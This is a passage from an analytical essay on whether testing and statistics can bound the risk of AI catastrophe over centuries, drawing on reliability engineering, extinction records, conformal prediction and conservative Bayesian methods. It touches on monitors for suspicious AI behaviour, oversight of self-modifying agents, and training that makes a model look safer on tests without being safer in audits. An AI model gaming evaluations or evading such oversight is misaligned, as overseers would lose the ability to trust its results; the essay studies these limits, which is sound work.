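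Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA by a different calculation. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, so its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. With ten copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies, 114 years. Such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies, and a test that stops at the first failure gives only a crude estimate. These figures assume a constant failure rate, and a changing one would require more testing.

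Splitting the system into parts shortens the test only if engineers know that the parts fail independently, which a short test cannot show. Suppose that three teams write separate versions of a program and the versions vote on every output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Engineers would then need to test only for the one-in-a-million figure, which is feasible. But Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and that, unknown to anyone, fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who assumed independence could run them for a century, most likely see no joint failure, and estimate a failure rate for the system that is hundreds of times too low. When Knight and Leveson tried 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more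 common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

Testing faster than real time is more promising. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system makes one decision a month, and each takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing could demonstrate the required reliability. They set this case aside because a flight-control computer takes in ten or more inputs every second, which leaves little room for speeding up. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a review of their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that very long simulated tests have become feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the test correctly judges the system's outputs. Checking the simulation for a braking system means checking a model of roads, but a simulation for catastrophic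 AI failure would have to cover every way an AI could bring down a civilisation, including ways nobody has thought of.

The 2011 review found the basic message of the 1993 paper still valid. There were limits to what anyone could credibly claim about a system before it had operated, and some requirements far exceeded those limits. Some requirements had also become stricter without matching progress in checking whether systems met them. Twenty years earlier, the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant was allowed a failure probability of at most one in 10 million each time it had to act. For a proposed new British reactor, the maximum was one in a billion.

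Many people, including some who agreed with Littlewood and Strigini, thought they had set a hard numerical limit on what can be shown, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They denied this: "Claiming that the same limits apply to all systems would be absurd." What can be shown depends on the system, the evidence available about it and the general state of knowledge, all of which can improve. Their argument therefore establishes that a clean record of feasible length cannot by itself prove a bound of 1% over 300 years, but leaves open whether other evidence could help prove it.

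If they rewrote the paper, they would put more weight on uncertainty about the argument itself, such as doubts about its assumptions. They also consider evidence that a program has no faults useful, particularly when the system has to last a long time. Such evidence would suit a 300-year guarantee, because the total risk from a lasting flaw can never exceed the probability that the flaw exists. But a clean record is also weak evidence that a system has no faults, since a system with a fault that rarely causes failure would nearly always have the same record.

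### Why more copies help with cars but not with civilisation

Some products have very low failure rates, and engineers know this because many copies have been in use at once. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault would probably never appear on a single machine, but it would appear about once a year across 5,000 machines.

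*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the rule of three to self-driving cars. People die on American roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, and concluded that nobody could demonstrate safety by test-driving before release. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel.

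The evidence on injuries is much stronger than a clean record could provide, because there have been enough crashes to count. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of roughly 1,025. But the cars can still perform poorly in particular situations. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, after three of them drove into an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic, though nobody was hurt. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, says the software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles behind these figures may have been driven with different technology from today's.

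It is tempting to do the same for AI catastrophe. Millions of copies of a model can run at once, so a single year without a catastrophe gives millions of copy-years of clean operation. Suppose that $n$ copies are in use and that each has its own independent hazard $\lambda$ of causing a catastrophe. After $t_0$ clean years, the rule of three gives

$$\lambda \le \frac{3}{n t_0}$$

With a million copies and one year without a catastrophe, this bound is only 3 in a million per copy per year. But civilisation is exposed to all the copies together, so its hazard is $n\lambda$, and multiplying the per-copy bound by $n$ gives $3/t_0$ again. Extra copies don't tighten the bound on the total hazard, because they increase the hazard by the same factor as the evidence. If the number of copies later grows tenfold, the same record supports a bound ten times higher.

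This cancellation doesn't apply to cars, because a passenger wants to know the risk of one journey. Engineers can measure that risk a thousand times as fast with a thousand cars as with one, and if one car crashes, they can investigate while the others keep running. An AI catastrophe would end the whole trial. The cancellation would also fail if a test ran far more copies than anyone would ever use afterwards, provided a failure in the test could not itself be the catastrophe. For the 1% target, the test would need about 300 times as many copy-years as the 300 years of use.

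The calculation still overstates the evidence from the copies, because it treats them as independent. They share one design and run during the same year. If an event that happens once a century, such as a war between major powers, would trigger the same flaw in all of them, a million copies running in a peaceful year provide no more evidence about that flaw than one copy does. Littlewood and Strigini add a similar qualification to their example of a success, the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

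### A record that is long enough

For natural disasters, humanity does have more than the 90,000 years without extinction that the rule of three requires. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use that record to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including unidentified ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite their figure of one in 870,000 a year.

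Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a method close to the rule of three. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and the probability of surviving that long at a constant extinction rate $\mu$ is $e^{-200{,}000\mu}$. At the target hazard of 3.35 in 100,000 a year, that probability is about one in 800. They compare each rate with one so low that survival is nearly certain, and report the rates that make survival ten times or a million times less probable. They repeat this for longer records, counting from older fossils found in Morocco or from the origin of the genus *Homo*.

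| Record | Yearly risk at which survival is 10 times less probable | Yearly risk at which survival is a million times less probable |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 (0.34% over 300 years) | 1 in 14,000 (2.1%) |
| 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 (0.22%) | 1 in 23,000 (1.3%) |
| 2 million years, genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 (0.03%) | 1 in 140,000 (0.2%) |

So observation alone supports a bound of under 1% over 300 years for at least one danger, though how firmly depends on the length of the record. The shortest record supports the bound only at the looser standard. The longest supports it at both standards, provided that the survival of earlier human species counts as evidence about ours.

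A constant hazard is plausible here for reasons that do not apply to AI. Asteroids and volcanoes do not react to what people do, and fossil records for many kinds of species fit a constant extinction risk fairly well. The same calculation also limits the average risk over the whole period, so the argument holds even if the hazard varied. That limit applies today as long as natural risk is no higher now than it was on average. It is probably lower, because humans are more numerous, live in more places and have better technology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note some exceptions. Air travel could spread a natural disease further, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack.

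They say no similar guarantee is possible for dangers that people have created. Nuclear weapons existed only in the last few decades of the 200,000 years. To show how much that matters, they cite John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that single year would have been more than four times their most cautious bound. For the same reason, the long record provides no information about the risk from AI, and the hazard from AI has not been nearly constant for long enough to provide a substitute.

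The natural bound also covers only extinction, and humans could permanently lose civilisation without going extinct. Civilisations have existed for only a few thousand years, so even for natural causes, the record relevant to their permanent loss is far shorter than 90,000 years.

### Only survivors can look back

Anyone who studies humanity's past is bound to find that humanity survived it. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, then every species that calculates its own extinction risk will have survived for at least that long, whether its risk was low or it was lucky. Such a species could not use its survival over that period as evidence that the risk was low.

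Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by adding a second random event to their model, in which a species becomes able to study its own history. They recalculate the bounds, counting only species that gain this ability before dying out. If the ability arises through a single chance step with a constant yearly probability, the bounds barely change. Even when that step would normally take billions of years, the bound of one in 87,000 rises by less than a factor of two, and the bound of one in 14,000 rises by a factor of about 1.2.

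A species that developed science despite a high risk of extinction would usually have a short record of survival. Suppose that species typically die out after 1,000 years and that science typically takes a million years to develop. Nearly all of the few species that develop science in time will have done so unusually early, with a record of about 1,000 years. A record of 200,000 years therefore remains strong evidence against such a high risk.

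The objection does succeed if science requires a fixed period that no species can shorten. If that period is 200,000 years, survival up to that point carries no information. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At an extinction risk of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is less than one in 200 million. The objection can explain survival at that risk only if early science is even less likely. They consider that assumption far too confident, since modern human behaviour appeared at very different times in different places. Evidence of artwork and advanced tools in parts of Africa dates from as early as 164,000 years ago, while the same transition became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

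They also check the bounds against evidence that is unlikely to be biased by the fact that humans survived. Even a high estimate for mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per million species a year, far below the most cautious bound of one in 14,000. *Homo erectus* lasted for more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million. Very large volcanic eruptions come close to the most cautious bound, at one every 17,000 years by a recent estimate, but most are probably survivable. The worst eruption of the past two million years was 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after it. None of this proves that the bounds are right, but there would be reason to doubt them if other species died out much faster or large disasters were much more frequent.

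The survivor objection has less force against a clean record for AI, because people could already keep records when the first AI systems appeared. Their existence didn't depend on any part of that record, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model applies no correction in such a case. Only a surviving civilisation can review the record in any later year. But at a hazard of 0.5 a year, civilisation would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a decade, so someone who started out believing in that hazard would have good reason to abandon the belief if civilisation were intact ten years later. Even with no discount for survivorship, ten clean years exclude only hazards above about 0.3 a year, some 9,000 times the target.

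## What statistics can and cannot promise about a changing process

The rule of three assumes a constant hazard. If the hazard can change, even 90,000 years without a catastrophe are evidence only about the hazard under the conditions of those years.

### Two worlds with the same past

Suppose that in year $T$ someone has to decide whether to issue a guarantee for the next 300 years, and could be in either of two worlds. In the steady world, the hazard always stays at one in 30,000 a year. In the turning world, it is the same until year $T$, then jumps to 1% a year. The probability of a catastrophe over the 300 years is 1% in the steady world and 95% in the turning world.

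Until year $T$, every possible record has the same probability in both worlds. A test's verdict depends only on the record, so each verdict also has the same probability in both. A test that approves the steady world 95% of the time therefore approves the turning world just as often. A stricter test would reject both worlds more often, and more data from before year $T$ would not help distinguish them. So no test on the record can bound the hazard after year $T$ without an assumption about how the hazard can change.

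Estimating the risk is no easier than testing for it. The true risks in the two worlds are 94 percentage points apart, so any single estimate is off by at least 47 points on average across the two.

The records don't have to match exactly for this to happen. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If two worlds are equally likely, their true risks differ by $\Delta$ and their records are a distance $d$ apart, then the average error of any estimate is at least

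$$\frac{\Delta}{4}(1-d)$$

as Srivastava (2026) proves in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. Srivastava is concerned with AI models that meet different inputs in use from those in testing, but the inequality holds for any pair of hypotheses.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an AI's choices. In its setting, an observer knows exactly how the AI behaves in one environment. The AI then learns that something in the environment has changed, but the observer doesn't know exactly how the AI understands the change. The proof constructs two models of the AI that both fit the earlier behaviour perfectly. The AI's preference for one action over another is as strong as possible in one model and as weak as possible in the other, so the observer can't predict the choice from the earlier behaviour.

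Taken alone, the two-worlds argument would also count against trusting a bridge. Engineers trust bridges because they know how fast steel corrodes, which they learned from other bridges and from laboratory tests. The argument shows that ruling out the turning world takes knowledge about change from some source other than the record, but it doesn't make that world likely. Such knowledge is much harder to get for AI, because the cause of the later danger may not exist yet.

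### A limit on the speed of change

The natural repair is to assume that things change slowly. Suppose that the distribution of what can happen in a year moves by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation from one year to the next. A catastrophe during the year is one of the events that this distribution covers, so its probability can rise by at most $\varepsilon$ a year. If the hazard is $h$ in year $T$, it is at most $h + k\varepsilon$ after $k$ more years, and the total risk over $N$ years is at most

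$$Nh + \varepsilon\,\frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

The second term grows with the square of the time because the allowance for change accumulates twice, first in the yearly hazard and then in the total. Even a very small $\varepsilon$ soon becomes expensive. Here it is 0.01%, and the hazard in year $T$ is zero:

| Years after $T$ | Highest possible hazard that year | Highest possible total risk |
|---|---|---|
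| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.55% |
| 14 | 0.14% | 1.04% |
| 50 | 0.50% | 12% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 40% |
| 300 | 3.0% | 99% |

The 1% budget is used up in the fourteenth year, even though the process started with zero hazard. To stay within 1% for 300 years, the yearly change could be at most about one in 4.5 million, assuming the initial hazard is still zero.

These are worst cases, and most change probably does not lead towards catastrophe, but the size of the change alone cannot exclude the worst case. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives a short proof. If a system fails on a single task, mixing a small share $\eta$ of that task into any distribution of tasks moves the distribution by at most $\eta$ and makes the probability of failure at least $\eta$. A tighter bound therefore requires knowing what kind of change is under way.

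A large distance also need not mean a large change in hazard. If all the users of a chatbot switched from English to Spanish, the distance between the old and new inputs would be close to 1, but the hazard might not change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that larger shifts do not, as a general rule, bring a larger risk of catastrophe, so people have to re-examine whether old evidence is relevant to the new conditions. One could respond by measuring only the changes that matter for safety, which at the limit means only changes in the probability of catastrophe. The assumption is then that the hazard will rise by at most $\varepsilon$ a year, which is very nearly what the guarantee was supposed to establish.

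It may be more natural to assume that the hazard can grow only by some percentage each year. This assumption is much more lenient at first. If the annual hazard starts at one in 30,000 and grows by 2% a year, the probability of catastrophe is only about 0.05% over the first 14 years, but it reaches 47% over 300 years. If the hazard started ten times lower, it could grow by about 1.2% a year and still meet the target.

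People could notice the drift and stop it if it also showed up in lesser incidents, and researchers do measure how fast AI systems change in ways that occur often enough to be counted. But suppose the drift of 0.01% a year affects only the chance of catastrophe. After 14 years, the drifting world has a 99% chance of having exactly the same record as a world with no hazard. Srivastava's inequality then implies that any forecast for the remaining 286 years would be wrong by at least 24 percentage points on average.

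### A rule of three for changing hazards

Some statistical methods don't require a constant hazard. Many of them use a supermartingale, a quantity that is never expected to rise, whatever has happened so far, such as a gambler's money in a casino where no bet favours the gambler. Ville's inequality dates from 1939, and *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) states it in its general form. If a supermartingale starts at 1 and never becomes negative, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. So a gambler who starts with $1 and can't borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20. This is true for any strategy and any length of play, even if the bets all differ and each depends on earlier results.

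A short derivation shows what this adds to the evidence from a clean record. Let $p_j$ be the hazard in year $j$, which may depend on anything that happened before. Imagine a bet that multiplies the stake by $e^{p_j}$ if the year passes without a catastrophe and loses everything otherwise. On average it multiplies the stake by $e^{p_j}(1-p_j)$, which is never more than 1, so the stake is a supermartingale. After $t$ clean years, a stake of 1 has grown to $e^{p_1+\dots+p_t}$. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. With 95% confidence, therefore, for as long as the record stays clean,

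$$\frac{p_1+\dots+p_t}{t} < \frac{\ln 20}{t} \approx \frac{3}{t}$$

This is the rule of three again, with the average of the hazards so far in place of the constant hazard. Unlike the ordinary rule, it holds in all years at once, so people can check the record every year and stop whenever they like without weakening the bound.

Statisticians call a series of bounds with this property a confidence sequence. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) constructs them for any measurements between 0 and 1, which again need not be i.i.d. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives approximate versions for large samples in which the averages and variances change over time. Both kinds of bound apply to the running average.

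A bound on the running average constrains only the years already observed. After 100 years without a catastrophe, it puts the sum of those years' hazards below 3. That is compatible with 99 years of almost no danger followed by a year with a 90% chance of catastrophe that civilisation happened to survive. The bound does not limit the hazard in year 101, and by the two-worlds argument, no better confidence sequence could limit it without a further assumption.

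### Predictions that keep up with change

Conformal prediction, a popular tool for forecasting with changing data, puts a margin around any model's forecasts so that the true value falls inside it a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. The simplest version finds the margin that would have covered 90% of the model's past errors and applies it to the next forecast. This works if past and future cases are exchangeable, which is de Finetti's condition that their order doesn't matter.

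In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) tested conformal prediction on data that were not exchangeable, meaning that their order mattered. They predicted the flow of electricity between two Australian states over two and a half years. The standard method produced ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, but they contained it only 85.2% of the time. When the same data were shuffled into random order, coverage was 89.9%, which suggests that change over time caused the shortfall. Using the original order again, the researchers gave recent errors more weight, so that an error from $k$ steps ago counted $0.99^k$ as much as a current one. This raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%.

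They also proved how much coverage the weighted method can lose. If the weights shrink by a factor $\rho$ at each step, and the distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01\%$, the loss is at most 2 percentage points, so the method covers the true value at least 88% of the time. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) gives a similar result for models that keep training as data arrive. There, the loss is at most twice the average distance between the past distributions and the next one.

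This loss stays at 2 points indefinitely, whereas the same rate of change used up the catastrophe budget in 14 years. The loss doesn't grow because conformal prediction looks only one step ahead and receives new data before the next forecast. A 300-year guarantee issued today has to cover its last year with today's data.

Even one step ahead, the method cannot certify very low risks. Barber and colleagues warn that a fixed loss can swamp a very low target, and their formula shows by how much. With $\rho = 0.99$, the method in effect remembers about 100 observations, which is too few to find a margin that errors exceed less than 1% of the time. In general, it can't certify an error rate below $1-\rho$ even with no drift. Adding the loss from drift gives

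$$(1-\rho) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\rho} \ge 2\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01\%$, the lowest error rate that the bound can certify is 2.8% per forecast, over 800 times the yearly risk that the target allows. Certifying that an event is rare requires many past observations, but older observations become less relevant as conditions change. Using an intermediate amount of past data works well for events that don't have to be this rare.

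The rate of change is itself an assumption. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) points out that, for methods that choose the weights from the data, nobody can compute the distances in such a bound from a single stream of data, and history is a single stream. Barber and colleagues also accept that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a new case that is nothing like the old ones.

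Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, found a way to do without any assumption about the data. Their method widens the margin after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. If $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ the rate for which the method sets its margin at step $t$, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule is

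$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\gamma$ controls the speed of adjustment. After $T$ forecasts, the share of misses differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

This holds even if an adversary chooses the data. A long run of misses pushes $\alpha_t$ below zero, which makes the margin infinitely wide, so the next forecast cannot miss. $\alpha_t$ therefore stays within a bounded range, and the long-run miss rate must approach its target.

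Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, with a target of 10% misses. It performed well on all of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a version with a fixed $\alpha_t$ failed badly. But at their setting of $\gamma = 0.005$, the share of misses is guaranteed to be within 1 percentage point of the target only after 18,100 forecasts, or about 72 years of trading days.

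This doesn't contradict the two-worlds argument, because Gibbs and Candès bound the average number of misses, not the chance of a miss on any particular day. The misses can bunch together in a crisis. The method also requires observing each miss and continuing afterwards. That suits a monitor that flags suspicious AI behaviour, if people later discover what it missed and can repair the damage. It doesn't suit catastrophes, because nobody would be left to widen the margin after a miss.

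Later versions adapt faster but have the same limit. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives results for shorter periods, but they apply to coverage only if the chance of a miss varies smoothly with the margin setting. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) uses new data to correct old errors, but its guarantee is still about the long-run average.

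### A quantity that is never expected to get worse

Researchers have also debated a more ambitious use of supermartingales, for "tiling agents". These are AI systems that rewrite themselves or build successors, with the aim that each version preserves the safety of the one before. Even tiny independent risks would add up over a billion modifications, so some researchers looked for mathematical proofs. A critic replied that proof was not the only option, because a supermartingale could bound the risk over extremely long periods, even with randomness at each step, if every possible step towards failure came with a compensating chance of a step away from it.

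Another participant worked out what this would mean. Let $X_t$ be a civilisation's margin of safety in year $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Catastrophe happens if the margin reaches 0, and after that it stays at 0. Now suppose that the civilisation finds a strategy under which the margin is never expected to fall. Its expected value in any later year is then at least $X_0$. Since the margin can't exceed 1, its expected value can't exceed the probability that it is above 0. Therefore

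$$P(\text{survive to year } t) \ge E[X_t] \ge X_0$$

A civilisation that starts at 0.99 has at most a 1% chance of catastrophe over 300 years, or over 300 million. (The supermartingale here is $1-X_t$, the distance from complete safety.)

The participant who derived this wondered whether it only restated the problem, since it doesn't explain how to find such a strategy. The critic thought the restatement was valuable because it suggests that an AI should take a risk only if it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks by at least as much. A sceptic asked where the underlying probabilities would come from, and argued that statistical testing couldn't supply them because without i.i.d. data every change of context breaks the guarantee. The critic replied that not all statistical tests assume i.i.d. data.

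That answer is correct, as the rule of three for changing hazards shows, but the proposal still fails. Tests that drop the i.i.d. assumption either bound an average over the past or need another premise about the future, such as a limit on how fast the process changes. The sceptic was therefore right to reject this use of statistics, though wrong about statistics in general. The derivation does show that a long guarantee is compatible with some risk at every step, but its weak point is the assumption that the margin is never expected to fall, which has to hold in every future year.

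A calculation shows how demanding that premise is. Suppose that each year brings either catastrophe, with probability $h_t$, or survival. Because catastrophe reduces the margin to zero, the margin must grow by a factor of at least $1/(1-h_t)$ in each year of survival to keep its expected value from falling. But it starts at 0.99 and can't exceed 1, so the factors $(1-h_t)$ must multiply to at least 0.99. The yearly risks must therefore have a finite sum, here at most about 1%.

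The second calculation concerns small mistakes. If the margin actually falls by an average of $\delta$ a year, the guaranteed chance of survival also falls by $\delta$ a year. A $\delta$ of 3.3 in 100,000 adds about one more percentage point to the risk over 300 years. Relying on the guarantee therefore requires knowing the expected change in the margin about as precisely as one would otherwise need to know the hazard. Schemes that approve or block an AI's changes to itself try to enforce a condition of this kind, and they raise the same question about where the probabilities come from.

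### When the new system is probably better

Developers usually replace an AI system because they think the new one is better. If they are right, some of the evidence from the old system should carry over. But Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that the industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict, since small changes seldom ruin a reliable system and the old record is still relevant even if it counts for less.

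Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much it should count. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes a few beliefs that an assessor can justify and reports the worst result that any prior consistent with them would give. Their typical case is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The assessor has confidence $c$ that the new software is at least as reliable as the old, and a doubt $q$ that the old software fails more often than once in $1/p$ demands. If $c$ is greater than $q$, then before any tests the new software's expected probability of failure is at most

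$$1-(c-q)(1-p)$$

Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old software fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new software is no worse. The worst-case probability that the new software fails on its next demand is then 11.1%, because the formula treats nearly all the remaining doubt as a chance that the new software fails every time. Software that bad would fail its first test, so even a little testing lowers the figure sharply. After ten demands without a failure, the worst case is 0.51%, and after 1,000 it is 0.104%. But it never falls below 0.1%, however long the tests continue, because the assessor never claimed that the old software was better than that. The method can preserve confidence in a low risk when software is replaced, but only if the assessor already has that confidence in the old software.

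Littlewood and colleagues also found that using the distribution of beliefs about the old software as the prior for the new can be too optimistic, even when the new software is certainly no worse. Suppose the improvement turns software that fails often into software that fails occasionally. The new version is better, but it is also more likely to pass the tests with its faults undiscovered. In one of their examples, after 100,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case probability of failure is 0.0026%, about three times the figure from reusing the old beliefs.

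The same approach works when the surroundings change and the system doesn't. Salako and colleagues imagine a driverless car that has operated in City A and is moving to City B. The company wants 95% confidence that the car causes at most one fatality per 100 million miles in City B, which is roughly the human rate. It is already 90% confident that the car meets a goal 100 times stricter in each city, and 95% confident that City B is no more dangerous than City A. Write $g$ for the strict goal, $p$ for the human rate and $m$ for a minimum risk that no car can beat. Let $\theta$ be the 90% confidence and $\varphi$ the 95%. If the true rates in the two cities are $x$ and $y$, the probability of $n_A$ and $n_B$ miles without a fatality is $L(x,y) = (1-x)^{n_A}(1-y)^{n_B}$. The confidence in City B is then at least

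$$\frac{(\varphi+\theta-1)\,L(g,g)}{(\varphi+\theta-1)\,L(g,g)+(1-\varphi)\,L(m,p)+(\varphi-\theta)\,L(p,p)}$$

The first term in the denominator is the case in which the car meets the goal in both cities. In the second, it is almost perfectly safe in City A but only just misses the human rate in City B, and in the third it only just misses in both. The formula gives the following requirements:

| Miles without a fatality in City A | Miles needed without a fatality in City B |
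|---|---|
| 0 | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 7.55 billion | 87 million |

Experience in City A can reduce the testing needed in City B by almost four-fifths, but beyond a certain point, more experience in City A increases the testing needed again. After billions of clean miles, the car is probably almost perfect in City A, but the company's stated beliefs don't rule out that a car this good in City A is slightly too dangerous in City B. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody would believe this. They reply that, if so, the assessor has left out a belief that needs to be stated and justified.

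The calculation for each city still assumes that the miles are independent and equally risky. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to drop that assumption too, by including the assessor's doubts about it in the calculation.

Confidence in improvement still needs to be justified. Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar changes have made similar systems less reliable. Ordinary software has many bug fixes to count, but if neither of two AI models caused a catastrophe, nobody can observe which had the higher catastrophic hazard.

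The confidence must also hold across many replacements. If developers replace an AI design every ten years, three centuries will include about 30 replacements. To be 99% sure that none of them makes the system more dangerous, people would need 99.97% confidence in each, if the errors are independent. This is stricter than the 1% target, since a slightly more dangerous system need not cause a catastrophe, but it shows the scale of the problem. By the rule of three, supporting 99.97% confidence from experience alone would take about 9,000 earlier replacements of the same kind, none of which had increased the danger.

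## How AI systems, their surroundings and their developers change

A new design every ten years would be very slow by present standards. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of more than fifty tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Globaia, a website that charts these scores, the highest score rose from 122 in March 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4, to 174 in November 2026. The record passed from one company to another 12 times in that period, or about once every four months, not counting the times a company beat its own record.

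At this pace, the leading system would change 33 times in ten years, more than the earlier calculation's total of 30 replacements over three centuries. Over three centuries it would change nearly 1,000 times. Being 99% sure that none of those changes made the leading system more dangerous would require 99.999% confidence in each. The pace is unlikely to stay the same for that long, but nobody knows how it will change.

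### A new system every few months

A hazard can stay constant only if the system itself stays the same. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) explain in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence about an AI system holds only for the exact configuration that engineers tested, and expires when the model, the documents it draws on or its software tools change. Even a new prompt counts as a change, so engineers have to record it and retest whatever it affects. If a system modifies itself and keeps the modification, Pan and colleagues treat the result as a new version that has to qualify again.

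An AI system can change substantially between versions even when the version number barely changes. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch estimated a 99% probability that Astra was more capable than Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 also scored higher than expected from the recent trend, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point.

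The rate of improvement has also changed. The website Tech Jack Solutions summarises an analysis in which Epoch found that the best score rose by about 8.2 points a year before a break in 2024 and by about 15.5 points a year afterwards. If a bound had used the speed measured in 2023 as its limit on the speed of change, that limit would have been too low by a factor of almost two within about a year.

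These scores measure what models can do, so a higher score doesn't show that a model is less safe. But METR's reviewers judged the present risk from misalignment to be low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Each rise in capability weakens that reason, so reviewers would need another reason to keep judging the risk low.

The new reason might be that developers have trained the models to behave well, but then the good behaviour has to carry over to situations the training did not include. Anthropic's evidence on this is mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude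 to have, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey also wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

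The two findings are compatible, because the experiments show that good behaviour can carry over with the right kind of training, while Lindsey describes what often happens in practice. Neither establishes how often a model misbehaves in untested situations, which is needed to calculate a bound. The failed method in the May experiments shows a particular problem with relying on test results. It produced a model that looked safer on the test but was no safer in the audits, so a bound based on the test alone would have improved without justification.

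### The same system in a busier world

A system can also become less safe without changing. When software developers publish a security fix, attackers can study it to find the weakness it repairs and then attack users who have not yet installed it. This used to take a lot of time and expertise. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, used such fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The experiment took place offline, and the researchers could not repeat it with Chrome. Still, using those versions of Firefox became riskier when the model came out, even though their code had not changed.

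The number of AI systems at work is also growing. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the amount of work the world's AI chips could do if they ran agents grew 4.6-fold, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Companies already use much of this capacity for agents. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra reported in *AgentX* in August 2026 that long agent tasks dominated the traffic of AI models in commercial use. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion based on a cheaper one.

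Suppose that every action by an agent carries the same tiny, independent risk of causing catastrophe, and that people use all the capacity. The yearly hazard then grows as fast as the capacity does. At 4.6-fold a year, it grows about 2,000-fold ($4.6^5$) in five years, so a hazard that started at the target of one in 30,000 a year would reach about 7% a year.

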